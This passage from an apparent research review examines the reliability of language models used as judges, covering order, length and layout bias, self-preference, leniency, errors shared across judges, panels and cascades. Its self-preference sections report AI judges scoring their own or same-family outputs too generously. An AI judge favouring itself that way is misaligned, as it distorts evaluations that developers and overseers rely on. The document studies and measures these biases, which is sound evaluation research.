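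The researchers also report that judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, which they interpret as a failure to adapt. But the newer answers seem to be harder to judge even without training, since the untrained models also lost 3 to 5 points on them. After the combined training on older answers, the two 8-billion-parameter judges lost about 3 points each, no worse than the untrained models. Only Mistral-24B lost clearly more than it had before training, at 6 points compared with 3.

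Retraining a judge on newer answers reduced its accuracy on older ones only slightly, if at all. With the combined method, the change ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.1. A developer who updates a judge can therefore probably still use it to grade older models' answers, although any change of judge makes old and new benchmark scores harder to compare.

Unfamiliar rubrics seem to be a bigger problem. RubriX beat Jev by 18 points on new rubrics from its training sources, but it was not the most accurate judge on any of eight human-labelled test sets from other sources. Jev led on six of them, and the untrained Qwen3-8B, with reasoning still off, led on the other two, which were English learners' essays and counts of errors in legal answers. On those two sets, training a judge for rubrics made it less accurate than its starting model.

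Law was one of RubriX's weakest areas. On pass-or-fail checklists for legal answers, it was 14.1 points less accurate than Jev. But when the judges rated whether an answer had no errors of some kind, one, a few or many, 96.4% of RubriX's verdicts were within one level of the lawyers' counts, compared with 42.4% of Jev's. None of the three judges could reliably rank answers to the same legal task as the lawyers did, and their average correlations were all below 0.07.

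Whatever its accuracy, RubriX saves time when a rubric is reused. It converts each level description into numbers once and reuses them, so each later verdict takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is. With five levels of 3,000 tokens each, Jev takes 211 milliseconds and the untrained Qwen3-8B takes 516. But RubriX's first verdict on such a rubric takes more than 400 milliseconds, so it saves little time when every task has its own rubric, as in HealthBench.

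The results on unfamiliar rubrics suggest that the most informative test of a fine-tuned judge uses human labels from a source outside its training data. The test should also compare the judge with the untrained model, given the same rubric, a careful prompt and its reasoning switched on. Holding back some examples isn't enough, and neither is holding back some criteria from the same sources, as Paramasivam and Rajkumar did for their headline result.

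## Biases of individual judges

A *bias* is a consistent shift in a judge's verdicts caused by something the criterion doesn't mention, such as the length of an answer or the model that wrote it. Unlike random errors, biases don't cancel out over many verdicts.

Random inconsistency is different from bias. Suppose a judge scores 100 essays twice with the same prompt, and ten scores rise by a point while ten fall by a point. The judge has changed 20% of its scores, but the average is the same. Now suppose the second run uses a different layout for the essays, and 18 scores rise by a point while two fall by a point. The judge has again changed 20% of its scores, but the average has risen by 0.16 points. Many studies report only the share of verdicts that changed, which is the same in both cases. A good test also reports the direction of the changes and how many verdicts change when the judge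 is rerun on the same prompt.

Repeated votes reduce random inconsistency but not bias, because a bias affects every vote. Running the judge once with fixed random settings solves neither. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) repeated evaluations with different random seeds and found questionable consistency in several models. It argues that a single fixed run only hides the variation.

Studies of older models first reported most of the well-known biases. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) traces reports of order bias, length bias and self-preference to Zheng and colleagues in 2023 and follow-up work in 2024 and 2025. Newer studies show how much of each bias remains and whether it still occurs when the judge has a rubric.

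### The order of answers, levels and criteria

Researchers measure a judge's order bias by swapping the two answers it compares and counting how often its choice changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) applies this test to LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its choices, while four releases of the much stronger MiniMax M2 each changed between 11.7% and 14.7%.

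Across the eight judges in the study, accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of choices that changed when the order was swapped. Stronger judges seem less sensitive to order, but the eight come from only two families. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, since a judge that reverses its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders.

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't be biased by the order of the answers. But if the rubric has several levels, the judge still chooses from a list, and the order of that list can affect its choice.

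In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the levels of a five-point rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. On a benchmark of 2,780 responses, this changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores, 28.6% of Qwen3-32B's and 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's. Replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals also changed many scores. The larger Qwen model changed fewer scores than the smaller one in 13 of 16 comparisons across four datasets, tied in one and changed more in two.

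Li and colleagues did not repeat the original prompt as a control, so some of these score changes may be random. The changes also didn't make the scores worse overall. When the rubric listed its levels from 5 to 1, nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores changed, but their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. The usual order is a convention, and a judge's scores can depend on it without being more accurate when a rubric uses it.

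When the prompt included a reference answer with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers a similar score. A reference answer with the full 5 points didn't have this effect, and using one led to some of the highest agreement with people.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) used a better test for a consistent position preference. It put the five levels in ten orders, so that each level appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the work.

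In a second test, the judge scored several criteria in one call, and the researchers changed the order of the criteria. The table gives results for both tests on news summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first level listed | Chose the last level listed | Effect of criterion order, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.53 |
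| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.43 |

The last column compares a criterion's average score in its best position with its average score in its worst position, on a five-point scale. The largest change from moving a criterion was 0.80 points. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. A developer can avoid this bias by sending each criterion in a separate call.

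Neither bias consistently increased or decreased with model size. The larger GPT-OSS model had almost no preference for a position in the list of levels, but the larger Gemma model had a much stronger preference than the smaller one. Criterion order had less effect on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, but more effect on the larger GPT-OSS and Gemma models.

The order of levels still mattered when Xu and colleagues cut the rubric to two levels. Their measure of bias implies that Gemma-3-27B chose its favoured position about 59% of the time, while the GPT-OSS models were within 3 points of an even split. Ordinary yes-or-no criteria may produce less bias, because these two levels came from a longer scale and some of the graded work probably fitted neither description well.

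Averaging scores over several orders of the rubric's levels was the best remedy. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Running one order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. The improvement was mostly limited to judges with a strong bias, so a developer should test for the bias before paying for extra calls.

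Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Giving it worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-20B's bias fell sharply between low and medium effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

Order can also change individual scores without pushing them in a consistent direction. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt by score, first using the usual order of levels and then averaging scores over ten orders. With GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top answer still differed between the two rankings on 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Some of these changes probably come from ties, because whole-number scores often tie and averaged scores rarely do.

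Judges may also favour particular numbers wherever they appear. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Asato and colleagues (2026) estimated these preferences by having models generate random numbers, then used the results to adjust the probability of each score.

### Length and layout

Researchers measure length bias by making an answer longer without making it better. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues' measure of this bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. As with order, the stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias. More generally, irrelevant text can sway a judge's verdict.

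These judges compared two answers. There is much less evidence on how length and layout affect judges that apply a rubric to one answer, and most of it comes from a small test by RAND. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for checking a judge before it is used. A developer supplies a dataset and the judge's model, prompt and rubric. A language model then produces altered versions of the work, another model checks them, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The judge scores the accepted versions, and the tool reports how often the judge's score matches the expected one.

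The tool sends the judge altered versions that shouldn't change the score, such as ones with extra blank lines, paraphrasing, or a different length but the same content. It also sends versions that should change the score, such as a rewrite that clearly breaks the rubric. Identical copies serve as a control, which many bias studies lack.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. They scored student essays from 1 to 6 and gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often the judges' scores matched the expected ones, averaged over the four models.

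| Version of the work | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| New layout (average of three changes) | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| New wording, same meaning | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer, same content | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter, same content | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Results for unchanged copies cast doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout harm judges more than changes in wording. On essays, the judges matched the expected score slightly more often after a change in layout than when the text was unchanged. Claude's scores for unchanged essays correlated at 0.94 with the expected scores but differed from them by 0.9 points on average, which suggests a consistent difference in severity rather than a reaction to layout.

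The best support for a layout effect comes from HarmBench, where the match rate was about 13 points lower than for identical copies. On FORTRESS, the drop was only 5 points, and new wording lowered the match rate far more. Length shows no consistent pattern either, since longer versions had higher match rates than identical copies on essays and HarmBench but an 18-point lower rate on FORTRESS. The match rates also don't show whether the judges gave longer answers higher scores, as judges with a length bias would.

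These figures come from only ten source texts per benchmark, so they demonstrate the tool better than they estimate bias. The last row would be the most worrying result if it held up on a larger sample, because it suggests that judges often miss a change that should reverse their verdict. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites, so some of them may not have changed which verdict was correct.

A rubric that names the required content should reduce the influence of length on a verdict, but these results can't confirm that. Developers can test it on their own data by comparing scores for longer and shorter versions of a response with scores for identical copies. A tool that Dev and colleagues released in February 2026 automates this comparison.

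### Self-preference

A judge that often picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. A fair test of self-preference has to account for the quality of the answers, the judge's general leniency, and its ordinary mistakes.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. They looked only at criteria the work had failed, so a judge couldn't be right to pass them. They then compared two error rates:

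self-preference ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 1 when the two rates are equal.

The study covers 12 models and three benchmarks. IFEval contains simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. On LiveCodeBench, the judge decides whether a program passes a particular test. No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so its reference labels come from a majority vote of five models. The table shows nine of the 12 judges.

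| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

An objective rubric doesn't remove self-preference. Most judges on LiveCodeBench had a self-preference ratio significantly above 1. On IFEval most ratios were close to 1, and only two of the 12 were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.48 to 2.53.

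GPT-5's ratio of 20 makes its bias look larger than it is, because the denominator is small. GPT-5 judged about 97% of LiveCodeBench tests correctly overall and rarely passed other models' failures. If, for example, it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own, and its own programs failed 5% of the tests, the score it gave itself would be only one percentage point too high.

GPT-5 is also a strong programmer, so its remaining mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, which suggests that difficulty explains some but not all of the effect. The ratio was zero in the easiest group. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from about 6 to 1.13 in the hardest group but was higher in the easier ones.

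The ratio can also exceed 1 without favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it again when it judges the program. This would inflate the model's score, and hiding the author's identity or changing the style wouldn't fix it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to remove this kind of mistake from earlier pairwise experiments. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose the other model's answer as it was to choose its own, it is confused by the question rather than biased towards itself.

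On average, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. It also reversed the apparent effect of model size. The table shows Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

| Judge size | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
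|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, so they often chose losing answers, and chose their own as often as other models'. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers.

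Differences in answer quality may still explain some of this rise. Roytburg and colleagues matched answers by whether they lost but didn't account for how badly. A 32-billion-parameter model's losing answers may be better than those of the other models, which would give the judge a legitimate reason to choose them more often. Also, on AlpacaEval, three models rather than people voted on which answer lost.

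A third method compares answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers from 20 models and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair, compared with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its own answers.

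More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. But the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between answers counted as equal, so some of those pairs probably weren't equal. Three experts who grouped answers by quality still agreed with the method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, judges showed 31.5% less self-preference on average when they compared answers on separate qualities instead of making one overall choice. Pombal and colleagues likewise found much less self-preference when judges applied yes-or-no criteria than when they compared two answers. However, judges given one criterion at a time showed slightly more self-preference than judges given the whole rubric at once. The benefit probably comes from giving the judge specific requirements and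 no rival answer, rather than from splitting the judging into the smallest possible calls.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also measured in points how much judges favor themselves. They subtracted the reference score from a judge's score for each model, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 too many, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B each gave themselves about one point too few.

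These figures are weaker evidence than the results on objective criteria. If GPT-5's medical answers have strengths that the five reference models miss, GPT-5 could be right to score them higher. The five reference models also voted on the reference labels and GPT-5 did not, which pulls the labels towards the five models' verdicts.

Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker for criteria about following instructions. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference on IFEval without lowering accuracy, but some remained. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference, but higher reasoning effort did not.

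Pombal and colleagues found that a judge's bias toward its own outputs can extend to other models in its family. On HealthBench, for instance, Gemma judges tended to score other Gemma models too generously. The simplest precaution is to avoid judges from the same family as any model being compared.

### Leniency

Judges with similar accuracy can differ widely in leniency, the share of their errors in which they pass work that should fail. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models match exam answers to known solutions. The models' accuracy ranged only from 94.1% to 97.9%, but their leniency varied far more.

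The table shows leniency on the 124 near-agreement items, where at least 90% but not all of the judge set-ups agreed, and on the 47 disputed items, which people labelled. The number of errors is in brackets.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Leniency, near-agreement items | Leniency, disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 100% (27) | 96.8% (187) |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 73.3% (15) | 88.7% (106) |
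| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 55.0% (40) | 60.2% (93) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 25.0% (4) | 79.5% (88) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 23.8% (21) | 89.3% (112) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 15.4% (52) | 63.6% (77) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.1% | 14.3% (21) | 75.0% (84) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 0% (5) | 72.8% (103) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 0% (57) | 64.4% (101) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.9% | 0% (21) | 60.4% (53) |

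The shares on near-agreement items range from 0% to 100%, but some are based on very few errors, such as GPT-5.5's five and Kimi K3's four. The majority verdict also served as the correct answer on these items, so an "error" means only that the judge disagreed with nearly all the other set-ups.

On the disputed items, which have more errors and human labels, leniency ranged from 60% to 97%. These figures don't prove that every judge leans towards passing work, because if most disputed answers were wrong, most of a guessing judge's errors would also be wrongful passes. Comparing judges on the same items avoids this problem, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient in both groups.

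Vaugrante and Hagendorff warn that Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may partly reflect a preference for a related model, since another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote all the answers. This can't be tested with their data, because the judges graded no answers from unrelated models. Running Gemini 3.7 Flash on wrong answers from several vendors' models would show whether it is lenient with all of them.

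Detailed instructions made most judges stricter but had little effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose leniency was 97.4% with the shortest prompt and 96.8% with the longest. With the same change in prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's leniency fell from 64.0% to 13.8%.

A judge's leniency can also change with the task, even within one vendor's models. In a test with the Judge Reliability Harness, Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents responding to harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 records edited to break the rubric and wrongly failed 1 of 16 edited to follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter, missing 2 and wrongly failing 4. The samples are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge will be equally lenient on different tasks.

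Combining judges that err in opposite directions reduces bias. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate sentiment and toxicity, the choice of model accounted for most of the differences in the direction of error. Averaging three judges built on different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced the average offset from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Adding a fourth or fifth judge helped little.

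## Errors that different judges share

A second judge can correct the first only where the second is right and the first is wrong. How often that happens depends on how much their errors overlap, which their separate accuracy scores don't measure.

Suppose judges A and B are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no criteria. If their errors are independent, B will also be wrong on about a fifth of the 20 criteria A gets wrong, so they will share about four errors. If the same criteria are hard for both, they might share 15.

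| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Only A right | 16 | 5 |
| Only B right | 16 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |

If a person settled every disagreement correctly, accuracy would rise to 96% with independent errors but only to 85% with overlapping ones. Overlapping errors leave fewer disagreements to settle, 10 instead of 32, but the person never reviews 15 of A's 20 errors because both judges make them.

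### How often judges repeat each other's mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch measured this overlap on the 5,003 cases in their nine datasets. Each case pairs one criterion with one piece of work. They ran Jev and the three fast general-purpose judges in September 2026 and added the Decider in October. Because decision models write no text, while general-purpose judges reason before they answer, one might expect the two kinds to err on different cases.

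The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets that use criteria with levels (84 errors in all) and looked up how the three general-purpose judges had answered in the same cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Some of this repetition would happen anyway. If every judge is harsh about grammar, they will often agree on a grammar score that is too low. The baseline is therefore how often each judge gives the same wrong answer in similar cases. For example, suppose Jev put an essay at level 1 for grammar and the human label was level 2. The baseline for Gemini is the share of other essays with a grammar label of 2 that Gemini put at level 1. Averaged over all 252 verdicts, the baseline predicts 50.3% repetition.

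| Errors examined | Repeated by general-purpose judges | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's most confident, seven datasets with levels | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider's most confident, same datasets | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Jev's most confident, medical replies | 88.9% | 27.8% |
| Decider's most confident, medical replies | 44.4% | 24.8% |
| All of Jev's, medical replies | 55.8% | 27.5% |

The baseline accounts for how harsh a judge generally is on a criterion, but not for differences between pieces of work. Many judges will give a 1 to an unusually error-ridden essay labeled 2, and that may be reasonable if the essay is a borderline case. In datasets with several raters per case, human raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 confident errors.

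Disagreement between raters can't fully explain this, though. On the medical replies, physicians were unanimous in 11 of the 12 cases, but the general-purpose judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts.

Shared training data may contribute to these errors. Perplexity's released training code for the Decider uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three judges, to label artificial examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data, so outsiders can't check it for a similar link.

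The Decider's errors on the English learners' essays are an odd exception. The other judges repeated its exact answer in only 16 of 36 verdicts, slightly fewer than expected. In the other 20, they placed the essay even further below the human label, so none of the 36 verdicts helped correct the Decider's errors.

### Judges that are all too harsh

On six of the seven datasets with levels, Jev and all three general-purpose judges had a negative severity offset, meaning they placed work lower on average than the human raters did. The Decider did so on only four.

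The offset was largest on the learners' essays, a sample of 258 from the ELLIPSE collection. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion. In the human labels, 36.3% of the cases were at level 4 or 5, while Jev and the three fast judges each put at most 4.2% there.

Part of the gap comes from rounding half-level averages up, so the offsets below use the unrounded averages.

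| Judge | Offset, in levels | Accuracy, halves rounded up | Accuracy, halves rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −1.01 | 13.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.04 | 14.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.93 | 15.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.54 | 29.8% | 57.6% |
| Decider | −0.23 | 47.1% | 62.3% |

Jev graded harshly but ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did. Its rank correlation with the raters' average was 0.481, and the two raters' correlation with each other was 0.483. This comparison slightly favours Jev because an average is less noisy than one person's score. When the researchers moved every verdict up one level, accuracy against the rounded-up labels rose to 46.8% for Luna and 59.6% for Gemini. They chose that shift using the same essays, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

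Rao and Callison-Burch consider several causes and conclude that their data can't separate them. Some fit the essays better than others.

Random errors in the labels are the least likely explanation for the shared errors. They would put some of the judges' mistakes above the label and some below, but 99.5% of Jev's mistakes were below. Rounding halves up accounts for only about 0.23 levels of the gap.

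Only one of the 1,548 labels was a 1, but Luna gave that score 376 times, and even Gemini gave it 30 times. A reluctance to give top marks would explain the shortage of 4s and 5s, but not these extra 1s. On one dataset of assistant replies, several of the shared errors were instead top marks for coherence that the human labels didn't support.

The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric left out. They were trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they knew how many errors are normal in that group. The judges had only the written levels. For grammar, these differ by little more than a word: errors "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", and "few or no". The cohesion levels mention features a reader can identify, such as transitional phrases. Jev and the three fast judges matched 36% to 45% of the cohesion labels, close to the 45% for human raters. They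 matched only 0.4% to 19% of the grammar labels, compared with 50% for human raters.

Ratings from two sets of chatbot conversations also suggest that raters use more than the text. Both sets were scored on how engaging each reply was, using an identically worded criterion. In one set, the raters gave the top level 59% of the time, and the judges were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low. In the other, the raters gave it 35% of the time, and the judges were at most 0.31 levels too low. The raters seem to have judged each reply against the others in its set, though the same pattern would appear if the judges were reluctant to give top marks.

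Literal reading is closely related to missing conventions, because a judge that doesn't know the convention has only the literal text. The essay rubric describes level 5 as "native-like facility", and a judge that reads this literally will grade a teenager who is still learning English harshly. The Decider is evidence against both explanations, because it read the same text without any sample essays and came close to the human raters. It may have learned human rating habits from training on other material, but there is no direct evidence of this.

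Sometimes the judges' literal reading is better than the raters' reading. One answer in another dataset claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of three raters called the answer "entirely accurate" and the third "mostly accurate", while every judge chose "partially accurate". The judges' choice counts as a shared error even though they had spotted a false claim.

Rao and Callison-Burch propose showing the judges sample essays for each level to see whether the offset shrinks, but they didn't run the experiment. A related result from Hong and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because calibrating with 200 human-scored examples substantially improved agreement on learners' essays.

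### Why another study found little overlap

Peng and colleagues found low error overlap among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 (16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records), which seems to contradict these results.

Much of the contrast comes from the measure. Those figures are probably shares of all the errors that either of two judges makes, while Rao and Callison-Burch divide by one judge's errors, which gives a larger number. For two judges with equally many errors, the conversion is:

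share of one judge's errors that the other repeats = 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap)

On this reading, each judge repeated about 28% of another's errors on reports and 34% on coding records, compared with about 8% and 13% if the errors were independent. The closest comparison in the other study is the last row of the earlier table, where the general-purpose judges repeated 55.8% of another's errors. That row also covers yes-or-no criteria and includes all errors, not only the most confident ones.

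The remaining difference probably has several sources. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and rechecked disputed labels, which eliminates many cases where judges agree with each other but the label is doubtful. Their texts are also far longer, and two judges that overlook evidence in a long record may overlook different parts of it. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict while the other two were too permissive, and a wrongful fail cannot be the same error as a wrongful pass.

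For long records, then, a second judge looks more useful. If two judges are each wrong on 13 of 100 coding criteria and each repeat 34% of the other's errors, they would disagree on about 17 criteria. A person who settled those correctly would cut the errors from 13 to between 4 and 5.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Rao and Callison-Burch cite two broader studies that suggest better models share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) covered more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

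There is less evidence from rubric judging, and it doesn't show a clear rise in shared errors. The more expensive general-purpose judges repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's, slightly less than the fast judges did. But two of the three expensive judges were older than the fast models they replaced, so this is a poor test of capability. With more reasoning effort, the fast judges still repeated 97.2% of Jev's errors.

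As judges improve, they can share a larger fraction of their errors but fewer errors in total. If two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 criteria and share half of those errors, they have 10 in common. If better versions are each wrong on 5 and share 80% of those errors, they have only 4 in common. However, comparing the better pair's verdicts would reveal only one in five of each judge's errors, instead of half.

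### Panels of different judges

The case for panels dates from *Replacing Judges with Juries* by Verga and colleagues (2024). According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the study found that a panel of smaller, more varied models agreed better with people than a single judge did, showed less self-preference and cost much less.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, averaging three judges' scores reduced the average offset by 35% to 37%, but the offsets were already small. On a seven-point scale, a single judge was off by an average of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so averaging removed roughly 0.03 and 0.06 points. These figures describe each judge's average across all sentences, not its error on a single sentence.

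Averaging worked there because some models scored too high and others too low. It can't remove a bias that all the judges share, which was the problem on the learners' essays. Rao and Callison-Burch's panel used the middle verdict of the three fast general-purpose judges, or the majority verdict on yes-or-no criteria. On the essays, the panel was 12.8 points less accurate than Gemini alone, because the two harsher judges outvoted it. Jev and the three fast judges were all wrong on 64.0% of the essay cases, so even always picking a correct judge when there was one would give only 36.0% accuracy.

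The panel did not beat the best single judge on any of the nine datasets, and it gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of the 84 confident errors. The comparison with the best judge is demanding, because the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which one it was. The panel was more accurate than the average of its three members on seven of the nine datasets, mostly by one to three points. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, but a developer who can label a few hundred cases may do better by finding the best one.

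### Passing uncertain cases on

In a *cascade*, a cheap judge decides every case and passes those below a set confidence level to a second judge. This seems bound to improve accuracy when the second judge is better on the uncertain cases. But compared with using the second judge for everything, only the cases that the first judge keeps can make a difference:

gain over the second judge = share of cases kept × (first judge's accuracy on them − second judge's accuracy on them)

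In one cascade on assistant replies, Jev kept 301 of 352 cases and sent the other 51 to Gemini. Only Gemini was right on 16 of those 51, and only Jev was right on 1. On the cases Jev kept, however, its accuracy was 54.5%, and Gemini's would have been 56.1%. The cascade's overall accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 54.3% for Gemini alone.

Across nine datasets, Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades improved only slightly on the best single judge. When they chose the confidence level on half of the work and tested it on the other half, the largest gain was 1.5 points for cascades starting with Jev and 1.2 for those starting with the Decider. The Jev cascades did worse than the best single judge on six datasets. Even with confidence levels chosen in hindsight, no cascade gained more than 2.7 points with a fast second judge, or 1.7 with a more expensive one. The Decider cascades gained little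 partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on most of the datasets.

The savings are much larger. The table shows cascades that start with Jev and pass cases to the best general-purpose judge for each dataset, with the confidence level set to match that judge's accuracy.

| Work judged | Cost compared with the general-purpose judge alone | Change in accuracy on new cases, in points |
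|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 6.6% | +1.2 |
| Medical replies | 15.6% | −0.5 |
| English learners' essays | 99.8% | −0.1 |
| Single chatbot turns | 45.5% | −0.7 |
| Whole dialogues | 77.9% | −2.1 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 35.6% | −1.8 |
| Answers to Reddit questions | 39.0% | −0.7 |
| Replies in fact-based chats | 47.5% | −1.1 |
| Replies in persona-based chats | 31.3% | −0.2 |

The cascade cost less than half as much as the general-purpose judge on seven of the nine datasets. Shared errors help here, because a developer loses little by skipping a second judge that would have made the same mistake. When the general-purpose judge scored the whole rubric in one call, it became cheaper, and the cascade cost less than half as much on only four datasets.

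On the essays, Jev was wrong about equally often whether it was confident or not. Its confidence therefore couldn't be used to choose which judgments to pass on, and matching Gemini meant passing on nearly all of them.

*Trust or Escalate* by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) uses a sample with human labels to set the confidence level, to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. The human labels can also expose errors that all the judges share. But on work like the essays, a high target rate would probably leave the cheap judge with almost nothing to decide.

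The second judge can also be a person. Deng and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each student answer and withheld the grade when too few runs agreed. With two possible labels, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% cut the share of answers the model graded from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised its accuracy on those answers from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five labels, the share fell from 92.8% to 54.0% and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%. Even if people perfectly graded all the answers withheld at the 95% level, overall accuracy would be about 84% with two labels and 81% with five, because the model repeats many of its mistakes in almost every run.

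Disagreement between different models may be a better warning. In the financial study by Luan and colleagues, three models split on 616 of 4,052 verdicts. The three human analysts split on 60% of those, compared with 17% of the verdicts on which the models were unanimous. But the models were unanimous far more often, so their splits flagged only 39% of the cases that divided the analysts.

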